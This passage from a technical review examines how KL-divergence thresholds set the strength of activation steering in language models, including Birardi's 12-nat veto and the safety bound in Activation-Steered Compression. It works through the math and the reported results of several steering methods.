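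Candidates that pass can have very different KLs. For PCA on extrinsic hallucination, the check lowered Llama's coefficient at layer 14 from 3 to 2. Under the quadratic law, KL at 2 is four ninths of KL at 3, so if 3 failed and 2 passed, KL at 2 could be anywhere from 0.044 to 0.1 nats. When 1 passes and 2 fails, the range for KL at 1 is 0.025 to 0.1 nats. Since the effect of a small push grows with the square root of KL, a vector at the top of this second range has twice the effect it would have at the bottom. A ranking of methods chosen this way therefore partly reflects how close each one's KL is to the limit. *SteerCheck* avoids this by bringing every vector to the same KL.

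Some of the rejected candidates would have been useful if applied more selectively. In a third setting, Siu and colleagues dropped the KL check and steered only when a prompt's hidden state was similar enough to a stored vector. For refusal, this was as effective as unchecked steering, and its side effects were close to those with the check. It did worse on bias, where the target questions were so similar to the Alpaca instructions that steering was often applied when it shouldn't have been.

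### What justifies 0.1

Siu and colleagues justify their KL limit of 0.1 by convention. They compare it with having no limit, but not with 0.05 or 0.2, so their results support using a limit but don't show that 0.1 is the best value. In an early version of the paper, they wrote the limit as "10%", but KL isn't a percentage.

A cut-off on KL also limits the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, or 22% for a KL of 0.1 nats. The same bound holds for averages over prompts. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), which uses KL to compare prompts, cites the inequality as a reason for choosing KL. Whether a 22% shift is tolerable depends on which tokens it moves between, since a shift from "Sure" to "Certainly" usually matters less than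 one from "Yes" to "No".

The limit applies to an average, so it also only weakly constrains the KL on any single prompt. With 171 instructions, a candidate could in principle pass with a KL of 17 nats on one and zero on the rest.

Other studies also filter strengths and then pick the best, but they measure damage differently. *LocUS* (2026) accepts a strength if perplexity on Wikipedia text is at most twice the unsteered model's and MMLU accuracy is at least 99% of the original. Doubling perplexity raises cross-entropy by $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats per token. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, where the rise in cross-entropy equals forward KL, that is nearly seven times the 0.1 that Siu and colleagues allow. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses a language model to judge fluency. It argues that nearby thresholds would filter largely the same cases but reports no formal comparison,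 so its threshold is no better tested than Siu and colleagues' 0.1.

### A veto at 12 nats

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) sets a limit 120 times higher. Birardi gives Gemma-2-2B prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing some city, and tries to make it name another state's capital. The intervention turns off features associated with the original state and multiplies those associated with the new one by a factor $M$, normally 20. Features are units of a separate network trained to break the model's computation into interpretable parts. A trial is a hit if the new capital appears in the model's continuation.

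Birardi measured the forward KL of the first generated token for ten pairs of states at multipliers of 5, 10 and 20. None of the 11 trials at 12 nats or more was a hit, compared with 7 of the 19 trials below 12. Three of the 12 misses in the lower group were correct answers that the scoring failed to recognise, such as "Saint Paul" for "St. Paul", but even if these are counted as hits, a KL under 12 nats is a poor sign of success. The evidence for rejecting everything above 12 nats is also weak. Zero hits in 11 independent trials would be compatible with a true hit rate of up to about 24%, and these trials are not independent because they include repeated measurements of the same pairs. Birardi also appears to have chosen the limit using the same data.

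According to Birardi, KL rises almost linearly with $M$. Straight lines fit eight of the ten pairs with an $R^2$ above 0.93, and the steepest slope is about five times the shallowest. But each line has only three points. A straight line fitted to a curve proportional to $M^2$ at the same multipliers would have an $R^2$ of 0.98, so the good fit doesn't show that the relationship is linear. The intercepts, which run from 5.1 to 13.7 nats, are better evidence against a purely quadratic curve, because a line fitted to one would have a negative intercept.

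The retry rule uses these lines. It starts with a run at $M = 20$. If KL is 12 or more, one further run at another multiplier gives a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$. The line reaches 12 nats at

$$M_{\text{crit}} = \frac{12 - b}{a},$$

and the next run uses 80% of that value, rounded down. For Kansas to Oklahoma, the slope is 0.318 and the intercept 8.28. The line gives 14.6 nats at a multiplier of 20, so the rule calls for a retry. The critical multiplier is $3.72 / 0.318 = 11.7$, and 80% of it is 9.4, so the next run uses 9. Applied to Birardi's fitted lines, the rule gives these results:

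| Pair | Slope | Intercept | KL at $M = 20$ | Critical $M$ | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas to Oklahoma | 0.318 | 8.28 | 14.6 | 11.7 | 9 |
| Florida to Oklahoma | 0.263 | 10.06 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 5 |
| Indiana to Arkansas | 0.374 | 5.09 | 12.6 | 18.5 | 14 |
| Vermont to Kansas | 0.079 | 8.43 | 10.0 | – | none needed |
| Hawaii to Oklahoma | 0.109 | 13.69 | 15.9 | below zero | none; the rule gives up |

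At a multiplier of 9, the Kansas line predicts 11.1 nats. Cutting the multiplier by more than half lowers the predicted KL by only a quarter, because most of the KL comes from the intercept. The multiplier the rule gives also tends to be too high. When Birardi searched a wide range of multipliers for pairs that had failed at 20, 87% of the successes came at about 2.4 or 6.9. Indiana to Arkansas produced "Little Rock" at a multiplier of 5, but the rule would give 14. In one group of failed trials with Oklahoma as the new state, lowering the multiplier to 5 made 37 of 42 succeed, without any KL calculation.

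### Why 12 nats is outside the small-push law

The quadratic law assumes that steering shifts the logits by much less than 1. At a forward KL of 12 nats, a typical token from the unsteered model is about 163,000 times less likely under steering ($e^{12}$). On the Kansas line, doubling the multiplier from 10 to 20 raises KL from 11.5 to 14.6, whereas under the law it would quadruple.

The soup example shows how a quadratic curve can turn into a straight line. Raise the logit of "salty", which has probability 0.1, by $c$. The forward KL is

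$$\log(0.9 + 0.1e^{c}) - 0.1c .$$

The KL divergence is about $0.045c^2$ for small $c$ and about $0.9c - 2.3$ for large $c$. When $c$ is large, "salty" already has nearly all the probability, and each further unit of $c$ makes the other words $e$ times less likely.

That line has a negative intercept, while all of Birardi's are positive. Birardi's may be positive partly because a multiplier of zero still leaves the original state's features turned off, so the model isn't back to its unsteered condition. This can't be the whole explanation, since the pairs with more features turned off tended to have lower intercepts. KL may also climb steeply below a multiplier of 5, where the fits have no data. The line also fails above a multiplier of about 50, where KL levels off.

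### Why thresholds don't transfer

Siu and colleagues measure KL on instructions unrelated to the target, where ideally nothing changes, whereas Birardi measures it on the prompt whose answer is supposed to change. If steering successfully gives 90% of the probability to a capital that had almost none in the unsteered model, all the other tokens share the remaining 10%, so the forward KL must be at least about $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. A limit of 0.1 on that prompt would reject every such success, and a limit of 12 on neutral instructions would accept interventions that wreck the output.

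How strict a KL threshold is also depends on which tokens are included. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that the KL between steered and original models peaks in the first few tokens of a response and then settles, so the same limit is probably stricter on the first token than on the average over an answer. Including prompt tokens in the average can loosen the limit further. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), a study of how storing weights at lower precision changes a model's output, scores only response tokens because prompt tokens dilute the average. If steering starts after a 90-token prompt and the response is ten tokens long, the average KL over all 100 tokens is a tenth of the average over the response.

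Some studies add up KL instead of averaging it. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), which pushes a model's responses towards a higher reward, considers only totals below 10 nats for a whole response, because models beyond that show clear signs of overfitting. Over 100 tokens, a total of 10 nats averages 0.1 per token. Birardi's veto has a higher limit, 12, for a single token, but the two limits aren't directly comparable because the first applies to reverse KL and the second to forward KL.

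## Setting strength token by token from KL

A cut-off applies one strength to every token, although using the same strength can overturn one prediction and barely affect the next. An alternative is to choose a new strength before each token. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) proposed an early way to do this with KL in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*.

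### Testing each token with a strong push

Scalena and colleagues steer with mean-difference vectors built from 30 pairs of prompts. Each prompt contains four worked examples of either a property, such as answering in Italian, or its opposite. They compute a separate vector for each step of the answer and add it to the output of every attention head. At a strength of 1, they add the measured difference unscaled.

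Before each token, the method runs the model on the text so far, once without steering and once at a strength of 2. It then sets the strength for that token to the KL between the two predictions, up to a maximum of 2:

$$c_t = \min\big(\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_t\,\|\,\tilde q_t),\; 2\big).$$

The tildes mark truncated distributions. The method takes the most likely tokens from each distribution until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, which was 40% in the main experiments. It merges the two lists, drops all other tokens and rescales both distributions to sum to one. This way, tokens that the model would hardly ever pick don't affect the strength.

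Truncation also makes the rule work somewhat like a switch. If the same token has more than 40% of the probability in both distributions, it is the only one left on the list. Both truncated distributions then give it a probability of 1, so the strength is zero. This happens even if the strong push cuts the token's probability from 95% to 45%, which is a KL of at least 0.59 nats between the full distributions. When the push makes a different token the most likely, both tokens stay on the list and the KL can be large.

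The rule exists because an answer tends to continue as it began. Once a model has written a few words of Italian, that text keeps it writing Italian, and Scalena and colleagues suspected that further steering mostly made the text less fluent. At that point even strong steering barely changes the prediction, so the KL is close to zero and the steering stops.

Steering for one property takes three forward passes per token instead of one: without steering, at a strength of 2, and at the chosen strength. Each additional property adds a pass because the method tests each property separately and gives it its own strength. The method never measures how far the combined vectors move the prediction.

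Using a number of nats as a strength is also arbitrary. Halving the vector's length and testing at a strength of 4 would leave the test and its KL unchanged, but the chosen strength would push half as hard. The choice of scale has a large effect on weakly responding tokens. Ignoring truncation, the quadratic law implies that a token with a KL of $K$ in the test has a KL of about $K^3/4$ at the chosen strength, so 1 nat in the test becomes about 0.25, and 0.2 becomes 0.002.

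### What dynamic strength gained

Scalena and colleagues tested the method on one model, Mistral 7B Instruct. They steered toward two properties at once, an unsafe or informal answer in a language other than English, and used automatic classifiers to check for each. They compared dynamic strength with steering only the first token, steering at a constant strength, and lowering the strength linearly to zero. In most cases, dynamic strength gave the best trade-off between showing the properties and staying fluent.

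To measure fluency, they took the answer the model gave when its prompt contained examples of the property, and compared that answer's perplexity under the steered model with its perplexity under the prompted one. A smaller gap counts as better. The averages appear only in plots, but the paper gives numbers for some sample answers. Each row below covers one question and one property, and every answer showed the target property.

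| Target | Constant, 1 | Constant, 2 | Falling from 2 | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.13 | 0.54 | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| French | 2.32 | 1.65 | 1.46 | 2.48 |
| Spanish | 3.45 | 2.32 | 2.77 | 3.26 |
| Chinese | 18.05 | 6.17 | 8.86 | 18.05 |
| Safe | 0.36 | 1.48 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Unsafe | 1.85 | 5.74 | 3.49 | 1.31 |
| Formal | 36.77 | 55.02 | 38.02 | 21.90 |

Dynamic strength did best on the unsafe and formal questions, but a constant strength of 2 did better in all four languages, by a factor of nearly three in Chinese. Although one question per row is very little evidence, the pattern suggests that the rule can avoid steering too hard but can also steer too weakly.

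The perplexity gap also depends on how strongly the model expects text in the right language, so a small gap doesn't show that the steered text reads well. When Scalena and colleagues steered only the first token towards Italian, the model began with "Due", Italian for "two", and continued in English as "Due to the arid climate". That answer was fluent, but its gap was 24.51. A constant strength of 4 produced broken Italian with a gap of only 3.85.

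The dynamic strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens. When steering toward a language, it dropped once the answer contained a few complete words in that language. It could rise again later. In unsafe answers, the words most closely tied to the unsafe request received more steering than ordinary words.

If most of the steering happens at the start, a fixed schedule might do just as well without the extra passes. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested this on OLMo 3 7B with five tasks: safety, sentiment, politeness and two answer formats. They steered only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there, and compared this with several longer schedules, including the dynamic rule. Steering one token usually preserved more of the model's general ability, while steering five gave more control over the behaviour. The longer schedules gave more control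 in several settings, but none consistently beat the short ones on both control and general ability.

That comparison may be unfair to the dynamic rule. Zhu and Zhu kept the original maximum of 2, but their vectors have length one by definition. For constant steering, they multiply the vector by the average length of the hidden state, which can be in the hundreds. If they applied the 2 directly to a vector of length one, the steering was very weak under the dynamic rule, both when testing its effect and when generating the output.

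Neither study equalizes the total amount of steering, so a schedule might do better because it steers less overall, regardless of which tokens it picks. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) partly controls for this when it compares two ways of choosing tokens. Both are based on how closely the hidden state aligns with the steering direction, and both steer the same share of tokens at the same strength. The same design could test whether KL is a good way to choose tokens, although steering the same share of tokens doesn't guarantee the same KL.

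### Turning the signal into a limit

The calibration in *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) responds to KL in the opposite direction from Scalena and colleagues' method, although the paper describes it as a simplified version of that method. Zhao, Tan and colleagues steer agents (language models that carry out tasks step by step) in four simulated environments that include household chores and online shopping. For each new task, the method finds the eight most similar past tasks and extracts a vector that separates effective behaviour from failures, such as repeating the same command. They add the vector at layers 17 to 19 of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, or 46 to 48 of MiniCPM3-4B.

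The strength is the largest value in a list $\mathcal A$ that keeps the forward KL within a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$c^* = \max\big\{c \in \mathcal A : \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_{t,c}) \le \epsilon\big\},$$

where $q_{t,c}$ is the prediction at strength $c$. Zhao and colleagues give neither the threshold nor the list, so it's impossible to tell how strict the limit was. They report these average scores across the four environments:

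| Model | No memory | One mean-difference vector for all tasks | Neural Procedural Memory | Written workflows | Workflows plus steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3-4B | 22.60 | 18.58 | 28.87 | 32.68 | 34.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.14 | 16.84 | 31.39 | 34.23 | 37.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.63 | 22.79 | 36.32 | 37.90 | 41.89 |

Steering with vectors from similar tasks helped all three models, and it also helped when the agents were given written instructions. A single mean-difference vector made all three worse. Either excessive strength or a poor direction could explain that. Zhao and colleagues didn't run their own method at a fixed strength, so the results don't show how much the KL limit contributed.

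It's also unclear whether the strength changes from token to token. The formula depends on the text so far, which suggests a new strength for each token. But the timing results list the search for a strength as a step of about 130 milliseconds, separate from decoding, and Zhao and colleagues say that steering adds no measurable delay to each token. They also describe the vector as applied constantly. These details fit better with choosing the strength once, much as *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) computes one KL-limited strength in advance. The search was the slowest part of the preparation, which took about 293 milliseconds in total, almost exactly as long as retrieving and reading a textual memory.

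### Two tokens under opposite rules

Suppose a steering vector for French raises the logit of the French option by 3 per unit of strength, and the model chooses between only two options for each token. At the start of an answer, it gives "Deux" a probability of 10% and "Two" 90%. A few words later, the answer is already in French, and the next French word has a probability of 99%. The KL limit is 0.1 nats, and the candidate strengths are 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2.

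| | Start of the answer | Later, already in French |
|---|---|---|
| Full KL at strength 2 | 3.12 nats | 0.05 nats |
| Strength under Dynamic Activation Composition | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of the French word | 97.8% | 99% |
| Strength under the KL limit | 0.25 | 2 |
| Probability of the French word | 19% | over 99.99% |

At the start, the KL of 3.12 exceeds the maximum strength of 2, so Dynamic Activation Composition steers at 2. Later, the same French word is most likely with and without steering, so truncation reduces the KL, and therefore the strength, to zero. Without truncation, the strength would be 0.05. Under the KL limit, the search gives a strength of 0.25 at the start because 0.5 would produce a KL of 0.149 nats, which exceeds the limit. At the later token, even a strength of 2 is within the limit.

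Let $f_t = v^\top F_t v$ be the output's sensitivity to the vector at token $t$. Ignoring truncation, the quadratic law implies that Dynamic Activation Composition sets the strength to about $2f_t$, up to its maximum, while the KL limit allows about $\sqrt{2\epsilon/f_t}$. As sensitivity rises, Dynamic Activation Composition therefore increases the strength until it reaches that maximum, while the KL limit reduces it.

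The strength of 2 at the later token looks harmless because it hardly changes the prediction. However, the tokens after it attend to the steered hidden state, so some of the effect may only appear further on. A limit on the next-token KL misses this delayed effect and also lets small changes add up over a long answer.

### When the behaviour needs a large change

The KL limit suits cases where preserving the model's normal predictions matters more than getting the behaviour every time. Steering can still change close decisions under this limit. Zhao and colleagues' agents always pick the most likely token, so steering changes an action only if it makes a different token the most likely. With two options and a limit of 0.1 nats, that is possible only if the model originally gave its top choice a probability below about 72%. Steering within such a limit could get an agent out of a loop when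 another command was nearly as likely, but it couldn't correct a mistake the model was confident in.

To get the French answer, steering must raise the probability of "Deux" to 50%, which takes a KL of 0.37 nats. Under any lower limit, "Two" remains the most likely first word. The same problem arises when steering toward a refusal that depends on its opening word, or toward "no" in place of a confident "yes". As with Birardi's prompts, the large KL at these tokens is the intended effect, and calibrating on neutral text would keep the limit from blocking it.

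Dynamic Activation Composition handles the first French word well, so it is better suited to starting a behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show. But a large KL doesn't mean that steering is useful. The KL is also large when steering would replace a correct date with a wrong one, and the method then steers harder at that token. The method caps the strength but not the resulting KL, which is 3.12 nats in the example.

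What both rules leave out is the benefit of steering at each token. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which steers models that generate text by repeatedly refining it, sets a total KL budget $B$ for all the refinement steps. In the notation used here, the budget is

$$\tfrac12\sum_t f_t\,c_t^2 \le B .$$

If a unit of strength at step $t$ improves the behaviour by $g_t$, the largest total improvement within this budget comes from making $c_t$ proportional to $g_t/f_t$. This means steering hardest at tokens where the benefit is largest relative to the sensitivity. The strengths that the KL limit allows would be optimal if the benefit were proportional to the square root of sensitivity, and those of Dynamic Activation Composition, below its maximum, would be optimal if it were proportional to the square of sensitivity. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the behaviour and can't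 be determined by measuring KL from the unsteered model.

Another option is to measure KL from a model prompted to show the behaviour. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) does this to evaluate a method that varies steering with the context. At intermediate layers, the method's predictions were closer to the prompted model's than those of constant-strength steering. If a French instruction makes "Deux" the likely first word, steering towards "Deux" lowers this KL, whereas replacing a correct date still raises it. The comparison requires a prompt that reliably produces the behaviour, and such a prompt may not exist for the behaviours people most want to steer.

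## Computing the largest strength within a KL limit: Activation-Steered Compression

Zhao and colleagues find the largest strength within a KL limit by trying several candidates. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram instead calculate it with a formula. The formula uses two numbers that describe how fast the logits change as the strength increases. If both numbers are correct, the forward KL provably stays within the limit.

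### Shortening a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and they often keep writing after they have solved the problem. QwQ-32B wrote 1,761 tokens when asked for the greater of two consecutive even integers whose product is 288, and it rechecked its answer, 18, several times. With Activation-Steered Compression (ASC), it wrote 788 tokens and gave the same answer.

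To build the steering vector, Azizi and colleagues take 50 questions and collect two chains of thought for each, the model's own verbose one and a concise, mostly mathematical one by GPT-4o. They run the model on each question followed by each of its chains and record the hidden state at the final token. The vector is the mean state for the concise chains minus the mean state for the verbose ones. ASC adds this vector at one layer for every token the model generates.

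Activation-Steered Compression limits the forward KL to 0.001 nats, a hundredth of the limit Siu and colleagues use. Under the quadratic law, this allows a tenth of the strength.

### From a KL limit to a strength

The first step is to bound how far the logits can move. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the hidden state at the steered layer. For a small strength $c$, the logits shift by about $cJv$. The layers above are nonlinear, so there is also a remainder $r$:

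$$\delta = cJv + r, \qquad \lVert cJv\rVert = ac, \qquad \lVert r\rVert \le \tfrac12 Lc^2 .$$

Here $a = \lVert Jv\rVert$ is the initial rate at which the logits move, and $L$ is a cap on how quickly that rate can change. The logits therefore move by at most $ac + \tfrac12Lc^2$, which is the formula for distance travelled with starting speed $a$, maximum acceleration $L$ and time $c$.

The second step turns this distance into KL. For small shifts, KL is half the variance of the logit shifts. An exact version holds for shifts of any size:

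$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(\delta)\,dt ,$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution after a fraction $t$ of the shift. The variance can never exceed $\tfrac12\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, because the largest eigenvalue of $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ is at most ½. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) shows that the eigenvalue approaches ½ when two tokens split nearly all the probability equally. Since $1-t$ integrates to another ½,

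$$\mathrm{KL} \le \tfrac14\lVert\delta\rVert^2 \le \tfrac14\big(ac + \tfrac12Lc^2\big)^2 .$$

To find the largest $c$ for a limit $\epsilon$, Azizi and colleagues multiply out the square, which gives terms in $c^2$, $c^3$ and $c^4$. They drop the last term and substitute $x = Lc/a$, leaving the cubic

$$x^3 + x^2 = \frac{4\epsilon L^2}{a^4} .$$

Its positive solution gives a provisional strength of $ax/L$. This is slightly too high because of the missing term, so Activation-Steered Compression multiplies it by a safety factor of $1 - x/4$.

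The cubic is unnecessary. The bound is a perfect square, so it equals $\epsilon$ when $ac + \tfrac12Lc^2 = 2\sqrt\epsilon$. This is a quadratic equation, and its solution is

$$c = \frac{-a + \sqrt{a^2 + 4L\sqrt\epsilon}}{L} .$$

It also covers the case $a = 0$, for which the paper needs a separate formula.

With $a = L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the exact solution is 0.0614 and the paper's rule gives 0.0604, which is less than 2% lower. The gap is much larger when the logits' response is strongly curved. With $L = 100$, the exact solution is 0.0269 and the paper's rule gives 0.0069. Once $L/a^2$ passes about 141, the safety factor reaches zero and the rule permits no steering.

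The safety factor can also make the computed strength fall as the limit loosens. With $a = L = 1$, the strength rises until the limit is 3 nats, then falls, and reaches zero at 20 nats. Azizi and colleagues say that $x$ stays below 4 in all practical cases, which keeps the factor positive. They don't report their values of $a$ and $L$, so it's unclear how much the approximation hurt their results.

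### How loose the bound is

The factor of ¼ is the smallest possible if only the length of the logit shift is known, but the resulting bound can be far larger than the actual KL. For example, adding 1 to all 100,000 of a model's logits changes no probabilities, so the KL is 0, but the squared length of the shift is 100,000 and the bound is 25,000 nats.

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proves a tighter bound. If $S$ is the largest logit shift minus the smallest, then $\mathrm{KL} \le S^2/8$. This is never higher than the bound based on length, and it is zero when all logits rise equally. The table compares the two, starting with the soup example:

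| Change to the logits | Forward KL | Bound from length, $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/4$ | Bound from range, $S^2/8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hot" raised by 1 after "The soup was" | 0.090 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| "salty" raised by 1 after "Straight off the boil, the soup was" | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 100,000 logits shifted at random, standard deviation 0.01 | about 0.00005 or less | 2.5 | about 0.001 |
| All 100,000 logits raised by 1 | 0 | 25,000 | 0 |

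The second row is loose because neither bound takes into account how certain the model is of the next word.

The third row is probably closest to what a steering vector does, since adding a vector at a middle layer changes every logit at least slightly. Those small changes add up in the length, even though most of the tokens have almost no probability. The bound from length is about 50,000 times the true KL here, so a strength calculated from it would be too low by a factor of about 220, compared with a factor of about four for the bound from range.

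*How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) proves the same length-based bound and adds a third bound, that KL can't exceed $S$. This is tighter than the other range bound for large shifts, where $S$ is above 8, but it makes no difference at a limit of 0.001 nats.

ASC could also estimate KL with almost no extra computation. It already computes $Jv$, the rate at which each logit moves, but keeps only its length. Taking the variance of these rates under the model's probabilities gives the quadratic law's estimate, $\tfrac12c^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(Jv)$. *Steering Without Breaking* uses this estimate for each step. It is accurate for small pushes but isn't a guaranteed upper limit.

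### Why the guarantee doesn't cover every token

The proof applies to one hidden state, using that state's values of $a$ and $L$. In practice, Azizi and colleagues estimate both from 50 hidden states and use the resulting strength everywhere. They take the median for $a$, so at about half of those states the logits respond faster than this value. Where the logits respond twice as fast, the main term of the bound is four times as large, or about 0.004 nats instead of 0.001.

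Activation-Steered Compression sets $L$ to the 95th percentile, which is more cautious but still leaves out the most curved cases. It also measures the curvature only where the push begins, whereas the proof requires the maximum along the whole push. Using the highest values among the 50 states would help but wouldn't guarantee anything about a new prompt.

A more serious gap is that the proof covers a change to one hidden state, while ASC changes one at every generated token. Later tokens attend to the steered states, so the prediction at the thousandth token reflects a thousand changes, but $a$ measures the effect of only the latest.

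The KL may still have stayed within 0.001, because the bound is so loose that a token could respond much faster than the median without exceeding the limit. But that looseness comes from how the bound treats the vocabulary, and there's no reason to expect it to be large enough to cover the accumulated effect of earlier pushes.

### Results on three models

Azizi and colleagues tested ASC on two sets of maths problems: MATH500, with 500 fairly hard questions, and GSM8K, with easier word problems. The arrows run from unsteered to steered:

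| Model | Strength | Layer | MATH500 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.275 | 21 | 3,984 → 1,543 | 88.8% → 89.0% | 1,080 → 536 | 88.6% → 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 0.46 | 21 | 3,554 → 2,353 | 89.2% → 89.2% | 2,610 → 850 | 89.1% → 89.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.50 | 57 | 4,508 → 2,222 | 93.8% → 94.2% | 1,530 → 830 | 96.5% → 96.4% |

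The reasoning became 34% to 67% shorter, and accuracy hardly changed. The 7B model's gain of 0.2 points on MATH500 equals one question. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so a small loss could go unnoticed.

The 50 calibration questions came from the same datasets as the test questions, and the paper doesn't say whether they were excluded from the test. This probably matters little, because vectors transferred well between datasets. With the GSM8K vector, the 7B model used 1,631 tokens on MATH500 and scored 88.8%. The GSM8K and MATH500 vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92.

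Results might differ on harder problems. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortened the reasoning of Qwen3 models with a different vector, added only at paragraph breaks. On GSM8K, the smallest model used 45.8% fewer tokens and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size. The vector suppressed necessary checks as well as unnecessary ones, and necessary checks are probably more common in hard problems.

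### Did the models stay within 0.001 nats?

Azizi and colleagues don't report the KL that their steered models reached, but the strengths they used give some indirect evidence. The formula never allows a strength above $2\sqrt\epsilon/a$, so it can give 0.275 for the 7B model only if $a$ is at most 0.23. At a typical calibration state, the logit shift computed this way would then have a length of at most 0.063.

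A shift that small can't change any token's probability by more than about 9%. For comparison, the formality vector that Venkatesh and Kurapath tested in Llama shifted the logits by 119.1. Small changes and the effects of earlier steering can add up over thousands of tokens, but it would be surprising if they made the reasoning 61% shorter.

In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried the same calibration on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, also with a limit of 0.001. Steering at the computed strength had essentially no effect on length or accuracy. On MATH500, the average length went from 6,675 tokens to 6,715. They call the computed strength "overly conservative", which is expected given how loose the bound is. Their test isn't an exact replication, since they used a different model and different training pairs, but it makes the large effects in the original experiments harder to explain.

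One possible explanation is the length of the vector. The proof assumes that $v$ has length one, but the method section defines it as a difference of averages, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling it for the experiments. If the vector did have length one, a strength of 0.275 would be very weak steering. Hidden states in the Qwen3-1.7B layer that Vitenko steered have a length of about 900, and Vitenko's main experiments added a vector as long as the state itself. Vitenko used a different model and steered fewer tokens, but the added vector was more than 3,000 times as long.

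An unnormalised vector would do no harm if the calibration and the steering both used it. Making $v$ ten times longer multiplies $a$ by 10 and $L$ by 100, and the formula then gives a tenth of the strength, so the push is unchanged. The calibration fails if it uses the vector scaled to length one but the steering uses the original. With an original length of 50, the push would be 50 times stronger than the calibrated push, and the main term of the bound would be 2,500 times larger, or up to 2.5 nats. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but it would explain both the strong effects in the original experiments and the lack of any in Sun and colleagues' test.

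### What the strength sweep shows

The main evidence for the formula is a sweep on the 7B model, in which Azizi and colleagues raised the strength from 0 to 0.5 on MATH500 and measured reasoning length and accuracy. At first the reasoning became much shorter with little loss of accuracy. Beyond a certain strength it kept getting shorter, but accuracy fell significantly. The formula gave a value of 0.275, close to the strength where that drop began.

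This result is useful for running that model on that kind of problem, but it is weaker as support for the theory, because the computed strength depends on the choice of $\epsilon$. When curvature is small, a limit of 0.0005 would have given a strength of about 0.19, and 0.002 would have given about 0.39. For any single curve, some value of $\epsilon$ will give a strength that matches the turning point, and the paper doesn't derive its choice of 0.001.

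The sweep gives another reason to doubt that the KL was so low. Under the quadratic law, raising the strength from the computed 0.275 to 0.5 multiplies KL by 3.3. If the KL was at most 0.001 nats at 0.275, it was at most about 0.003 at 0.5, a strength that clearly damaged the model's reasoning. Siu and colleagues accept interventions with 30 times that KL. A KL well above 0.001 at the computed strength is the simpler explanation, although long chains of thought may be unusually fragile, since one wrong step can spoil the answer.

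Results from the other two models give some support for calculating the strength separately for each model. QwQ-32B kept its accuracy at a strength of 0.50, which was too high for the 7B model, so one fixed strength would not have suited both. But a strength well below the turning point would also preserve accuracy, and without sweeps for those two models, we can't tell how close their strengths were to it.

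A better test would keep $\epsilon$ at 0.001 and run the sweep on several models and tasks, recording the measured KL at each strength. If accuracy started to fall at about the same KL each time, a KL limit would be a good way to choose the strength. If accuracy started to fall at about the same computed bound but at different KLs, the formula would be useful for a reason other than the one in the proof. Measuring KL takes one run each of the steered and unsteered models over the same text, which is hardly more work than computing the derivatives.

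The July 2026 version of *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* learns the vector from 100 pairs of verbose and concise chains while keeping the KL within a budget. Its abstract reports reductions of up to 69.4% on five benchmarks and no longer mentions a formula for the strength. The formula could only rescale a fixed direction, whereas a search with the budget in place from the start can select directions that shorten the reasoning with little increase in KL.

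## Penalising KL over a whole answer: Minimally Invasive Steering

Most of the KL limits so far apply to one prediction at a time. Steering shifts each prediction directly, but it also changes the words the model writes, and every later prediction depends on those words. When Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of a prompt, the model wrote "Sorry" and then refused without further steering.

### From one token to a whole answer

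The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. This gives the chain rule for the reverse KL of a whole answer:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, written by the steered model.

Suppose an answer has two tokens, and steering raises the probability that it starts with "Sorry" rather than "Sure" from 10% to 50%. The reverse KL at the first token is then 0.51 nats. At the second token, it is 0.5 nats after "Sorry" but only 0.01 after "Sure". The second token's average is 0.06 nats on text from the unsteered model, which rarely writes "Sorry", and 0.26 on text from the steered model. The whole answer has a reverse KL of 0.77 nats, and measuring it on unsteered text would underestimate it by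 a quarter.

Small KL divergences per token also add up over a long answer. A limit of 0.001 nats per token, as in Activation-Steered Compression, permits up to 2 nats over 2,000 tokens. For comparison, best-of-n sampling draws $n$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) bounds its KL by $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which reaches 2 nats at about $n = 19$.

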